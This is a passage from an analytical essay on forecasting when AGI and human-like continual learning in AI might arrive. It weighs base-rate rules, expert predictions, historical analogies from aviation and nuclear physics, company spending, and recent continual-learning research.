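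Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, but says a forecaster can start counting later, when success had become possible, or can model AGI as several achievements that must all be in place. In the second kind of model, the chance of success is close to zero at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He compared these models with the simple one, keeping the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25% in each. The chance by 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises with the number of achievements because the probability removed from the 1950s and 1960s has to go to later years.

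This is a good answer for someone who doesn't know how many of the achievements are still missing, but not for someone who does. If a forecaster knows that two unrelated achievements have been missing since 1956 and applies Laplace's rule to each, the chance of having both by 2036 is 4%, compared with 20% for one and 0.8% for three. Davidson deliberately left out such judgements because they require a view about the technology. A sceptic who can show that human-like learning needs several independent breakthroughs therefore has a strong objection to his figures, but can't show this from the length of the wait.

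He suspected that any reasonable alternative to repeated trials would change his result by less than a factor of two if it used the same beliefs about difficulty, though he admitted his argument for this was not conclusive. Since the inputs he considered gave results from 1% to 18%, the choice of model probably matters less than the choice of inputs.

### Gott's rule and the nine years since the transformer

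A rule associated with the astrophysicist Richard Gott appears to need no belief about difficulty at all. It assumes only that the present is a random moment in the wait. Suppose people have already waited T years, and the whole wait will last W years. The fraction that has passed, T/W, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than x years exactly when W is greater than T + x, which means that the fraction is less than T/(T + x). So

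P(waiting more than x years longer) = T/(T + x)

After T years without success, this method gives an even chance of success within another T years and a 25% chance within T/3. The popular version, Lindy's law, is that whatever has lasted T years will probably last about T more.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* used the rule in May 2026 to answer people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander dated modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to 2017. He then asked how long we should expect to wait for another advance as important as each. The last column below uses the same formula.

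| Waiting for an advance as large as | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

He pointed out that people who expect language models to reach AGI unaided think it will take about three to five years.

The calculation avoids the problem of starting in 1956 because it concerns how often the field produces large advances, rather than how long the field has lacked one particular ability. But it has much the same hidden assumption as Laplace's rule. As Davidson notes, dividing Laplace's trials into ever shorter periods produces the same distribution of waiting times as Gott's rule. After 70 years without success, Gott's rule gives a 12.5% chance of success in the next decade, and Laplace's gives 12.3%.

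### Whether 2026 is a random moment

This rule can go wrong, as Davidson shows with the example of a building that has stood for a month. The rule gives an even chance that someone will knock it down within another month, which is far too high because most buildings last for decades and this one is new. The same problem arises if the rule is applied to AI in 2018, one year after the transformer. It would have given a 25% chance of an equally important advance within four months.

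The error should be smaller by 2026. Davidson thinks the reasoning is approximately sound once a wait has lasted much longer than anyone expected, because its length then outweighs people's initial beliefs. But the nine years since 2017 are not long in that sense. Alexander's list of landmarks has 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network with several layers, which he dates to 1967) and modern deep learning, and seven more between deep learning and the transformer. Someone who knew this history in 2017 could easily have expected to wait fifteen or twenty years, and for that person the rule's 25% chance within three years is too high. Using half a virtual success instead of one, which Davidson also finds reasonable, lowers the estimate to 13%.

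Past waits can't confirm the rule either. A forecast of "within a third of the time so far" comes true only if someone makes it in the last quarter of the wait, which is about the last 11 years of a 43-year wait or the last 21 months of a seven-year wait. The forecast is therefore right for a quarter of any wait, whatever its length. That makes the rule look reliable on average, but it doesn't help us decide whether 2026 is in the last quarter of this wait.

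### One gap or all of them

Alexander uses only the time since the latest advance, but the earlier gaps in his list are also evidence of how often such advances come. Leaving aside the first neural networks, which he dates to the 1950s, his list has three advances that might be as important as the transformer, in 1967, 2010 and 2017. Three advances in the 70 years since Dartmouth imply an average chance of 4.3% a year, or 12% over three years, which is half his figure.

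The objection to this average is that the field was tiny in 1970. If the count starts just after deep learning in 2010, there has been one comparable advance in 16 years, which gives an 18% chance of another within three years. His list also includes the training methods that turned language models into chatbots in 2022 and the step-by-step reasoning of 2024. Counting those as equals gives three advances in 16 years and a 46% chance of another within three. But few people who say that AI needs a new paradigm would be satisfied with an advance of that size, because neither of those two gave models lasting learning.

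Large advances are also hard to recognise when they are new. By Alexander's account, five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, its first big commercial success, so a forecaster in 2019 might well have left the transformer off the list. Something from 2023 or 2024 may belong on the list now, in which case the wait he measures has already ended. His figure could therefore be too low, although nobody can say by how much.

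### Whether the next advance would be the right one

Predicting human-like learning from "a large advance within three years" also requires assuming that the next large advance will produce it. That advance might instead make models far cheaper to run, or much better at controlling robots, but still unable to learn a job.

If only half of such advances would supply human-like learning, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12.5%. It returns to 25% only when the chance of a large advance reaches 50%, which by Gott's rule takes nine years. The true chances would be slightly higher, because a second advance could arrive within the same period and supply human-like learning if the first did not. Gott's rule can't be used to calculate how much higher, because T is zero immediately after an advance, and the rule then predicts the next one at once.

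A chance of 1/2 may be too high. None of the six landmarks on Alexander's list supplied human-like learning. If each landmark counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives the seventh a 1/8 chance of supplying it, which would reduce the 25% to 3%. That seems too low, because the people behind the earlier landmarks were mostly trying to do other things, whereas companies and researchers are now working directly on lasting learning. A chance between 1/8 and 1/2 is easier to defend than either figure.

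Even the right idea would take time to become useful after it was published. Alexander replies that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computing power to train a promising new design at large scale almost immediately. His reply is persuasive about the cost of hardware, but less so about the work of making a new method stable and finding out what it needs. If that work took two years, the idea would have to appear within one year for a product to arrive within three. Gott's rule gives that a chance of only 10%, or 5% if half of such ideas would be the right kind.

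### More researchers, harder discoveries

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also considers whether the next paradigm will be harder to find than the last, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Alexander answers that fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances about constant. He adds that AI has grown unusually fast and that AI systems will soon contribute to the research. He therefore treats the wait predicted by Lindy's law as an upper bound and expects the next paradigm to come sooner.

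The first part of this agrees with Davidson's way of counting research. If every 1% increase in total research has the same chance of success, then a field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of 1% increases each year, even though each one takes more work than the last. The forecast for three years therefore stays at 25%.

To get a shorter wait, Alexander needs more than fast growth, because the nine years since the transformer were already years of fast growth. To count that growth again as a reason for optimism would repeat, in the other direction, the mistake of counting the years of failure twice. He needs one of two further claims:

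- Discoveries are not getting harder. If total research grows by 11% a year and every hour of it is worth the same, the next three years will contain about 60% as much work as the last nine, and Gott's rule applied to work instead of time gives 38%.
- Growth is about to speed up. If AI systems doubled the rate at which the 1% steps come, three years would count as six, and the chance would be 6/15, or 40%.

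The second claim is more plausible, since AI companies already use their models for much of their own programming. But finding a new way to learn takes more than programming, and Patel doubts that a machine without a child's learning abilities could discover those abilities.

Assuming a doubled pace, and that half of all large advances are of the right kind, the chance that an idea sufficient for human-like learning appears within three years is about 20%. If we use the average pace over all 70 years instead, the chance is 6%. Alexander's main conclusion holds in both cases, because even a 6% chance within three years is too high to treat as remote. But his comparison with the forecasts of people who expect language models to reach human-like learning on their own fails at 6%, because needing a new paradigm would then be a real reason to expect a longer wait.

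## Checking whether it would look close beforehand

Laplace's rule and similar rules ignore how close a field seems to success. Most people would give that a lot of weight. If human-like machine learning were only four years away, they would expect experts to have noticed.

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that experts might well not notice that human-like machine learning was close. He said that a breakthrough often seems decades away to the people working on it until shortly before it happens, because "decades away" usually means only that they don't see how to do it. That feels the same whether the breakthrough is two years away or fifty. He added that most experts know less than the best-informed people in the field, whose knowledge determines when the breakthrough comes. He also said that experts judge difficulty by this year's tools, although he thought tools improved so fast that one graduate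 student could do in a week anything the whole field had managed with neural networks about five years earlier.

Yudkowsky concluded that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI. He drew the analogy from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which a room filled with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, which is usually false. But everyone hears an alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thought AI might well produce the equivalent of smoke, results that worry some experts and that others explain away, but nothing that would make them all agree.

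The lack of an alarm doesn't make forecasting impossible, because some experts can read the signs correctly even when experts disagree about them. Yudkowsky's more relevant claim is that experts are about as likely to say "decades away" when a breakthrough is near as when it is distant. If he is right, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and hearing them say it should barely change anyone's forecast. His main evidence is what people said before the first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor.

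### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Yudkowsky says that Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in 1903. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* quotes Wilbur admitting to the remark, and Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* dates the admission to 1908. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered his brother saying a thousand years.

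All three versions are recollections by men who had since succeeded, and people tend to exaggerate how hopeless things looked before a success, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the versions agree that Wilbur was very pessimistic in August 1901, and his reasons are well documented. That summer's glider produced only about a third of the lift the brothers had calculated. When Wilbur tried to turn, it sometimes swung the other way, and one crash split his forehead.

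There were also good signs. One glide covered 389 feet, and the engineer Octave Chanute, who watched some of the tests, assured the brothers that nobody had ever done better. Wilbur still considered the experiments a failure because he was thinking about how far they had to go.

Yudkowsky's point about experts who know less than the leaders doesn't explain this mistake, since Wilbur was one of the leaders. He had discovered that something was wrong with the figures the brothers were using to calculate lift, and he took this as a setback, although it was what they needed to know. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured lift themselves.

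People outside the field made much worse predictions. Business Jet Traveler quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who in 1895 declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible, and a New York Times editorial that predicted the problem would take one million to ten million years to solve. The newspaper printed the editorial in October 1903, 69 days before the Wrights flew and two days after a rival's machine had failed.

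A forecast that an event is far off may have been reasonable even if the event happens soon afterward. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. If powered flight had a 2% chance of arriving each year, fifty years was the correct average wait in 1901, and there was a 4% chance of success within two years. We can't tell from Wilbur's remark whether he misjudged the odds or was merely surprised by the outcome.

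### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* points out that he limited the claim to the methods and knowledge physicists had at the time, and that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein were among those who agreed. With that condition he was right, because physicists were splitting atoms by bombarding them with particles, which used far more energy than it released. His remark became a bad forecast only when people dropped the condition, as people do in arguments about AI when they treat "not with present methods" as "not soon".

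That September, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a different method while crossing a London street, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote. If a neutron could split an atom and release more than one new neutron, those could split more atoms, and the reaction would sustain itself. The physicist Nina Byers writes in *Fermi and Szilard* (2002) that Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and spent years looking for an element that would work.

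Szilard's next actions support Yudkowsky better than either of the cases Yudkowsky chose. Szilard had believed in chain reactions longer than anyone else, but by his own later account he investigated indium, found that it would not work and abandoned the idea. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. The same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that neutrons split uranium. This was the discovery Szilard needed, and when he heard about it in January he cancelled his withdrawal by telegram.

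Yudkowsky's example is Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was supposedly 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The figure comes from Szilard's memory of a conversation early that year. Szilard had asked another physicist, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that they should keep ideas about a chain reaction secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When they asked him why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and so allow a chain reaction. He meant ten per cent, which Rabi said was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

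If Szilard remembered correctly, Yudkowsky has the number right, but the episode is a poor example of an expert failing to see what was coming. Fermi had thought of a chain reaction independently and was preparing an experiment to look for the neutrons. Nobody at Columbia University, where he and Szilard worked, had yet measured whether any were emitted. Fermi later explained that the number of neutrons was decisive, because a slightly higher or lower probability "might have made all the difference between possibility and impossibility". Ten per cent was a defensible guess about something he had not measured, and events with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

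Within weeks, on 3 March 1939, Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn saw the neutrons, about two for each one the uranium absorbed. Fermi's group and a team in Paris reached the same conclusion at about the same time. Later that year Szilard and Fermi made the opposite mistake. They believed they had shown that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out their error. Szilard switched to graphite in July. But the American government was slow to provide even $6,000 for materials, and by Szilard's account nobody in the United States did any experiments on the question between June 1939 and April 1940. Fermi's reactor finally ran on 2 December 1942.

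Physicists had almost no warning of a nuclear reactor until the discovery of fission, which came nearly four years before the first one ran. Anyone who read the journals in early 1939 could have known that a reactor was a serious possibility. If human-like learning also depends on one unexpected discovery, the field may look stuck until the month of that discovery and then need several years of visible work.

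### When "soon" was wrong

Sceptics can point to their own examples of predictions that were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the passage that AI Impacts quote, Chalmers describes a cycle, seen with direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, in which the pioneers of each new method made optimistic predictions and disappointment followed. He adds that many of the predictions were "not obviously unreasonable at the time".

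Other fields have similar records. Brooks, also quoted by AI Impacts, says controlled nuclear fusion has been forty years away for well over sixty years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, and in 2020 it had none.

Early aviation is another example. In a letter of January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright mocked three aviation enthusiasts in France who had predicted two years earlier that the French would surpass the Wrights within three months. He repeated his own prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. That month Henri Farman made the first circular flight of more than a kilometre to win a French prize, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The three men had been far too optimistic, and Wilbur had probably been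 too pessimistic again, though he could have argued that his rivals were copying him. He claimed to have avoided all predictions since his mistake in 1901, but his five-year prediction shows that he evidently had not.

### What the two lists leave out

People collect failed predictions of "never" after a technology arrives and failed predictions of "soon" while it is late, but they rarely repeat an expert's correct prediction of "fifty years". Because the forecasts in both collections were picked for having failed, adding more of them would not show how often such forecasts fail.

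How much we should learn from an expert's "decades away" depends on how often experts say it when a breakthrough is near, say less than five years off, and how often they say it when the breakthrough is distant. Suppose they say it 95% of the time when it is distant. If they also say it 80% of the time when it is near, hearing it should lower a 20% chance of near arrival only to 17%. If they say it 20% of the time when it is near, the chance should fall to 5%. Yudkowsky's cases show that experts sometimes say it when a breakthrough is near, but not whether they say it closer to 80% or 20% of the time.

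In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a larger database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts both most often said it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. If people tend to give the same distance whenever someone asks, the true distance can't have much influence on their answers. This supports Yudkowsky, but it counts against hopeful experts as much as doubtful ones. The database also covers only people willing to name a date.

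Surveys avoid that problem by asking everyone the same thing, but the wording then affects the answer. In 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years, while those asked the same about every occupation gave a 50% chance only within 121 years. Yudkowsky took the difference as a sign that the researchers had no real model of progress. A reader pointed out that the second group had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, each harder than the last, which may have pushed their final date back. Even so, an estimate that can nearly triple depending on how the question is asked is weak evidence about when machines will reach that level.

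AI Impacts has also studied how often technology advances suddenly. For dozens of measures, such as missile range, its researchers calculated how many years of progress on the earlier trend each new record represented. They found ten events that each made more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. They had partly looked for cases where a jump seemed likely, so these counts don't show how common jumps are in technology generally.

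A sudden improvement in performance can also follow a long warning. Explosives became thousands of times more powerful in 1945, but physicists had known about fission for more than six years. The bomb seemed sudden to most other people because they knew nothing about the work until they read about Hiroshima.

### Things language models would never do

At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said a robot could not empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The best systems were scoring 50% to 60% on these, and he was confident they would not reach 80% or 90%.

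The forecast about pronouns held for its two years, but not for much longer. Within months of the panel a system scored about 70%, and by the end of 2019 language models were scoring about 90%. The dishes have proved harder, and Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that because there was no human-like learner, teaching robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry still required going into a thousand homes.

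AI Impacts' 2019 list includes two more tasks that had defeated AI researchers for decades: handling objects well with a robot arm and answering open-ended questions. By early 2023, chatbots were answering open-ended questions for millions of people. Robot arms have improved much less. In 2022 LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He said that no text explains this, so even a distant successor of GPT-3 trained on text would never learn it. By the following year, language models were correctly answering that the object would move.

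Of these five claims, the three about language proved wrong within a few years, and the two about robots still hold. The sample is tiny, and the claims are on record because they were bold. The rest of the AI Impacts list is harder to score because items such as causal models, compositionality (building new meanings out of familiar parts) and transfer from one task to another have no agreed pass mark.

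Human-like learning resembles both groups. Much office work consists of text, which is cheap to store and copy. But testing whether learning lasts requires weeks of experience in a real workplace, which is slow and expensive to collect, like a robot's practice in people's kitchens.

### What a lack of early signs is worth

Expert opinion is only one possible sign. Another is a precursor, a weaker or partial form of the capacity that appears before the full one. Suppose that if human-like learning is near, there is an 80% chance that partial versions would already be visible, and that if it is distant, the chance is 40%. It can't be zero in the distant case because partial versions sometimes appear long before the real thing, as gliders did before aeroplanes. If nobody sees any, the likelihood ratio for near against distant is

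(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3

So the odds of near arrival fall to a third, and someone who began at 50% should now be at 25%.

This assumes that human-like learning would arrive gradually. If it might arrive suddenly, the chance of seeing signs beforehand is lower. If that chance is 50% instead of 80%, the ratio is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and the same person's probability falls only to 45%.

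The 50% could come from uncertainty about whether the capacity will arrive suddenly or gradually. Suppose a sudden arrival would give no warning, so we would be no more likely to see partial versions beforehand than if the capacity were distant. The table shows how the effect then depends on the chance that a near arrival would be gradual.

| Chance that a near arrival would be gradual | Chance of visible signs if it is near | Odds of near arrival after seeing none | Odds after seeing some |
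|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | × 0.33 | × 2 |
| 50% | 60% | × 0.67 | × 1.5 |
| 25% | 50% | × 0.83 | × 1.25 |
| 0% | 40% | × 1 | × 1 |

Someone who is certain that the capacity will arrive suddenly learns nothing from a lack of signs, so they can't count it as support for a sudden arrival soon. For someone on the second row, seeing no signs also changes how a near arrival would probably happen. Before looking, they thought gradual and sudden arrival were equally likely if the capacity was near. After seeing no signs, they should think sudden arrival is three times as likely as gradual arrival, because signs would usually have appeared before a gradual one.

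How far ahead signs would appear also matters. Suppose a forecaster gives human-like learning a 20% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2036, spread evenly across those years, and is sure that partial versions would appear exactly two years ahead. If there are none at the end of 2026, she can rule out 2027 and 2028, but the chance for the whole decade falls only to 17%. If she were instead sure they would appear five years ahead, it would fall to 11%. A lack of signs mostly lowers the chance of arrival in the next few years and barely changes the chance for the mid-2030s.

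But some weak forms of lasting learning already exist, and these count as signs. Continual-ARC reports that a small model got better at puzzles with unfamiliar rules after retraining, and Trajectory sells a system that retrains models on feedback from their users. So the last column of the table applies to anyone who expects human-like learning to come from language models.

It is less clear how much such results should count, because an impressive result may only show that a task was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky says Deep Blue mostly showed this about chess. He took AlphaGo more seriously because its methods seemed more general. By that standard, the Continual-ARC result is a modest sign that human-like learning is close, since the retraining depended on a stronger model to imitate. A result like this might be almost as likely to appear twenty years before human-like learning as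 two years before.

### Thirty person-years

Byrnes would not count any of these results as early forms of the learner he expects, since he thinks it will use a different method. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that once this method does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He says the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. His upper limit in calendar time is two years, which is how long a team of fifteen would take to do thirty person-years of work. His lower limit is zero, because a single training run might pass both points within a week.

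Byrnes's reason is that language models get most of their power from imitating human writing. This makes them useful early, but he thinks they have trouble going much beyond what people already know. A learner that has to work everything out for itself lacks this early advantage, so it remains unimpressive for most of its development. By the time it can do serious intellectual work, it has overcome every obstacle Byrnes can think of. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and then very little to go far beyond it.

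Byrnes expects the new method to get little attention or money until it can do something that language models can't. He compares it to probabilistic programming, which most people ignore even though it has a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters. Even once the new method works, its developers may prefer improving it to selling it, so customers might never get to try a weak version.

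Ryan, the reader who expects a worse version to come first, answers that programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability in chess and Go. He adds that imitating people can produce quite strong Go programs. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned from human games, and only a later version did without them. Ryan expects developers to mix the new method with imitation in the same way, because the mix would give them useful results sooner.

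He also uses the training record of AlphaGo Zero, the first version to learn without human games. Between hours 15 and 40 of one run, it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. This supports Byrnes, since the program had used less than three times as much computation by hour 40 as by hour 15. But Ryan thinks a single run makes progress look too fast. He estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much computation if engineers adapted the program to each amount.

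Byrnes can't think of anything that would hold a new method back for years, through hundreds of person-years of experiments, once it had started to do impressive things. He adds that researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers. Ryan answers that inefficiency could slow the method down. The first version to match top human experts might need a thousand times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime, and removing that disadvantage would take a while. Meanwhile the system would already be better than people at some tasks, and outsiders would probably notice.

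The history of Go programs supports Ryan's view more than Byrnes's, because the version that imitated human players came first and was famous. But Go is only one game, and nobody knows whether a partial version of the brain's way of learning would be useful. If human-like machine learning is near, a 50% to 75% chance that it would arrive gradually seems reasonable. On those figures, a lack of signs would multiply the odds that it is near by between 0.67 and 0.5.

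Byrnes himself relies on how things look today when he explains his forecast of 5 to 25 years. He doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years because of "where people are at right now" and how fast they have been progressing. But if the method will look irrelevant until two years or less before it succeeds, its unimpressive state today is hardly evidence against success in three or four years. Byrnes may see more than most people because he follows the research closely, but his theory gives him little reason to trust that impression, and he says he doesn't rule anything out.

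Patel, by contrast, expects human-like learning to arrive gradually. He thinks one company will make some initial progress on continual learning, competitors will copy it, and people will then improve it for years. If he is right, the weakness of present systems is evidence that human-level learning is more than a year or two away, because a version that close should already be doing a good deal of work.

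Another commenter in the discussion of Byrnes's essay suggests that a model's ability could improve gradually while its usefulness jumps. As long as the model makes occasional mistakes that matter, someone has to check its work, and the employer's costs can't fall below the cost of checking. When the model becomes reliable enough to work unchecked, that cost suddenly disappears. Someone tracking sales or employment would then get much less warning than someone tracking error rates.

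### What companies pay for

AI companies may know things about their own progress that outsiders don't, and their spending might reveal some of it. Patel argues that they would not train in skills one at a time if they expected a human-like learner soon. Earlier, this argument moved even odds only slightly. How far the odds shift depends on why the companies buy the training.

Companies may buy this training because it pays for itself quickly. Suppose that teaching a model to build financial spreadsheets costs $10 million and brings in $1 million a month, so the company recovers its money in ten months. Even if the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a human-like learner will make the training worthless within two years, the other 50% chance of earning at least $24 million is worth $12 million on average, which is more than the training costs. Such spending shows at most that the company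 doesn't expect the learner within the next year or so.

A second reason is the saving from building a skill in only once. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says people underrate how many skills are specific to one company. The number of company-specific skills is a good reason to think current models can't do most jobs. But the distinction between common and company-specific skills weakens his inference from the spending, because the skills he says AI companies are buying, such as using Excel, are mostly common ones. They would be worth building in even if a model could learn the rest at work. His inference would be stronger if companies were paying to train a separate model for each laboratory's slides.

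Some people who expect rapid progress give a third reason, that the training will help produce an automated AI researcher, which could then find a better way to learn. Patel answers that such a researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint. He is right, but a company could sell the consulting skills to pay for the research.

A reader of Patel's essay suggests that skill-by-skill training could become a way of learning on the job. A large group of AI agents might identify a missing skill from customers' complaints, build practice tasks for it, train on them and update every copy. From outside, this would look much like the spending that Patel takes as a sign that on-the-job learning is far off. The difference would be how much of the work people still do.

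Patel's case is stronger in robotics. People can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so he concludes that the main thing missing is the learning method. Recording chores in a thousand homes is slow and may not earn anything for years. A company that expected a human-like learner within two years would have much less reason to start. The time a project takes to pay for itself is therefore a better guide to a company's expectations than the amount it spends.

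Some money now goes into lasting learning itself, including at Trajectory and the start-up that Tech.eu profiled in 2026. Patel predicted that the large AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, though he still thought human-level learning was years away. He therefore expected companies to pay for prepared skills and early forms of on-the-job learning at the same time, so their spending on prepared skills is only weak evidence of when they think human-level learning will arrive.

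If Byrnes is right, watching the large companies is also a poor way to tell whether the next method is close. He expects it to come from small, openly published experiments, and a company that ignored them would keep buying Excel exercises until one of the experiments succeeded.

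## Estimating how much remains to be invented

Since neither expert opinion nor company spending shows reliably how close human-like learning is, a forecaster might instead estimate how much people still have to invent. Suppose the biologist's laboratory eventually gets a machine that learns its slides as a new assistant would. Looking back, one of these descriptions would be true:

- Present methods were enough once engineers extended them with longer contexts (the amount of text a model can work with at once), better written memory and frequent retraining.
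- Those extensions fell short, but one further advance on the scale of the transformer made up the difference.
- Researchers had to change something deeper, such as how neural networks learn, or whether to rely on neural networks alone.

Nobody knows which description will fit, so a forecaster needs to estimate how likely each one is and how long the work would take if it fits.

### Notes and retraining in place of lasting learning

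The most modest proposal doesn't change a model's parameters. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a model that writes two kinds of notes whenever it finishes a task. Short memories, such as which language a company prefers, go into the context of every later session. Detailed documentation goes into files that later copies can search. The essay says that developers already do this, though not very well, and that Amodei has described the idea on Patel's podcast.

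Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a context holds a million tokens and one task needs half of them, the other half is free for memories. A model that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each would fill the free half in 50 days. By then its developer may have released a better model, which could condense the old memories and keep adding to them. At only 1,000 tokens a day, the free half would last over a year.

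So space is probably not the main obstacle. To write a useful memory, a model has to work out what information a fresh copy of itself would lack, and the essay's author thinks current models are bad at this. The essay proposes fixing this with more reinforcement learning, though its author had not tried the method. A model would finish a task and write notes, a new copy would use them on further tasks, and training would reward notes that helped and penalize length. About 89% of the further tasks would be similar to the original, 10% unrelated and 1% identical, so the model would also learn when to ignore its notes.

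*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares changing a model's instructions with changing its parameters. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, three unrelated kinds of task in turn, with 500 training examples for each: using software tools, answering questions about company finances and answering biology questions. One method left the parameters fixed and repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions, keeping the versions that scored best. Accuracy on the finance questions rose by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the method moved on to biology.

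Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels, and it did change the model's parameters. This method, a form of self-distillation, trains the model on new examples while pulling its answers towards those of its earlier version. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* cites research finding that models forget much less when they learn from text they generated themselves, which suggests why a method like this might help.

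The same comparison also tested whether models could replace outdated facts, using batches of 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Self-distillation was poor at this, and reinforcement learning did better but was sensitive to errors in the reward. A laboratory assistant must both keep her old skills and drop a rule when the laboratory changes its stain. Notes did relatively well in a fourth setting, where a model worked in a web application and its earlier actions changed what it faced next. The model kept editing a set of written advice, which improved its results at every task length, although success still fell as tasks got longer.

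Even when retraining stores a fact, the model may be unable to use it well. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught models from the same Qwen3 family twenty facts, one after another. The models could recite a new fact more easily than use it. Varied examples helped them answer unfamiliar questions more than repetition did, so a retraining system would have to turn each of the biologist's corrections into many different exercises.

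These were small models, and large ones seem to have less trouble. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that companies already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage badly damaged what the model learned in the last. Larger networks forget less, and so do networks with more pretraining. The essay presents transfer as the greater concern. Someone who has learned hundreds of mathematical concepts picks up the next one faster, but language models, which have trained on a huge number of tasks, still can't learn a new field as efficiently as one might expect.

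That author thinks existing pieces might be enough if engineers combine them so that the model writes notes, retrieves them when needed, and later trains on their contents. The model would rely on its notes between rounds of retraining. *Prosaic Continual Learning* considers the extreme case in which the gap between new models shrinks from fifty days to a day or an hour, and sees no practical difference between that and continual learning. But this works only if each new model trains on what the laboratory taught the old one. A general model released every hour would be no better at the biologist's slides if her corrections never reached its developer. A separate model for each customer would solve that, but it would mean running many different models and retraining them all whenever a better one came out.

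### Byrnes on imitation

Byrnes, who thinks that notes can't hold new ways of thinking, also argues that training a model to imitate people can't make it a continual learner. His example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. It starts by playing at random, and a learning rule updates its parameters over a million steps until it plays well. Suppose engineers train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout its training, then freeze the transformer's parameters. The transformer might predict the moves of a beginner or an expert very well. But to keep learning as the program did, it would have to reproduce the effects of a million updates to the program's network while its own parameters stayed fixed. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a million steps of learning produce is to run them.

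Byrnes says the same about people. A language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. He accepts that an imitator with unlimited computing power could imitate that learning, and that real models can reproduce a few steps of it within a session, but he doubts that they could reproduce years of it.

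Much of the discussion below Byrnes's essay was about whether a transformer has enough layers to learn a new field. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Byrnes thinks the concepts in a new field build on each other, as eigenvectors build on matrix multiplication, in chains too long for the layers to work through. His main opponent answered that a model can get round this limit by writing down what its last layer has worked out and reading it back in at the first, but Byrnes was not persuaded. The opponent conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it, but still thought it could work.

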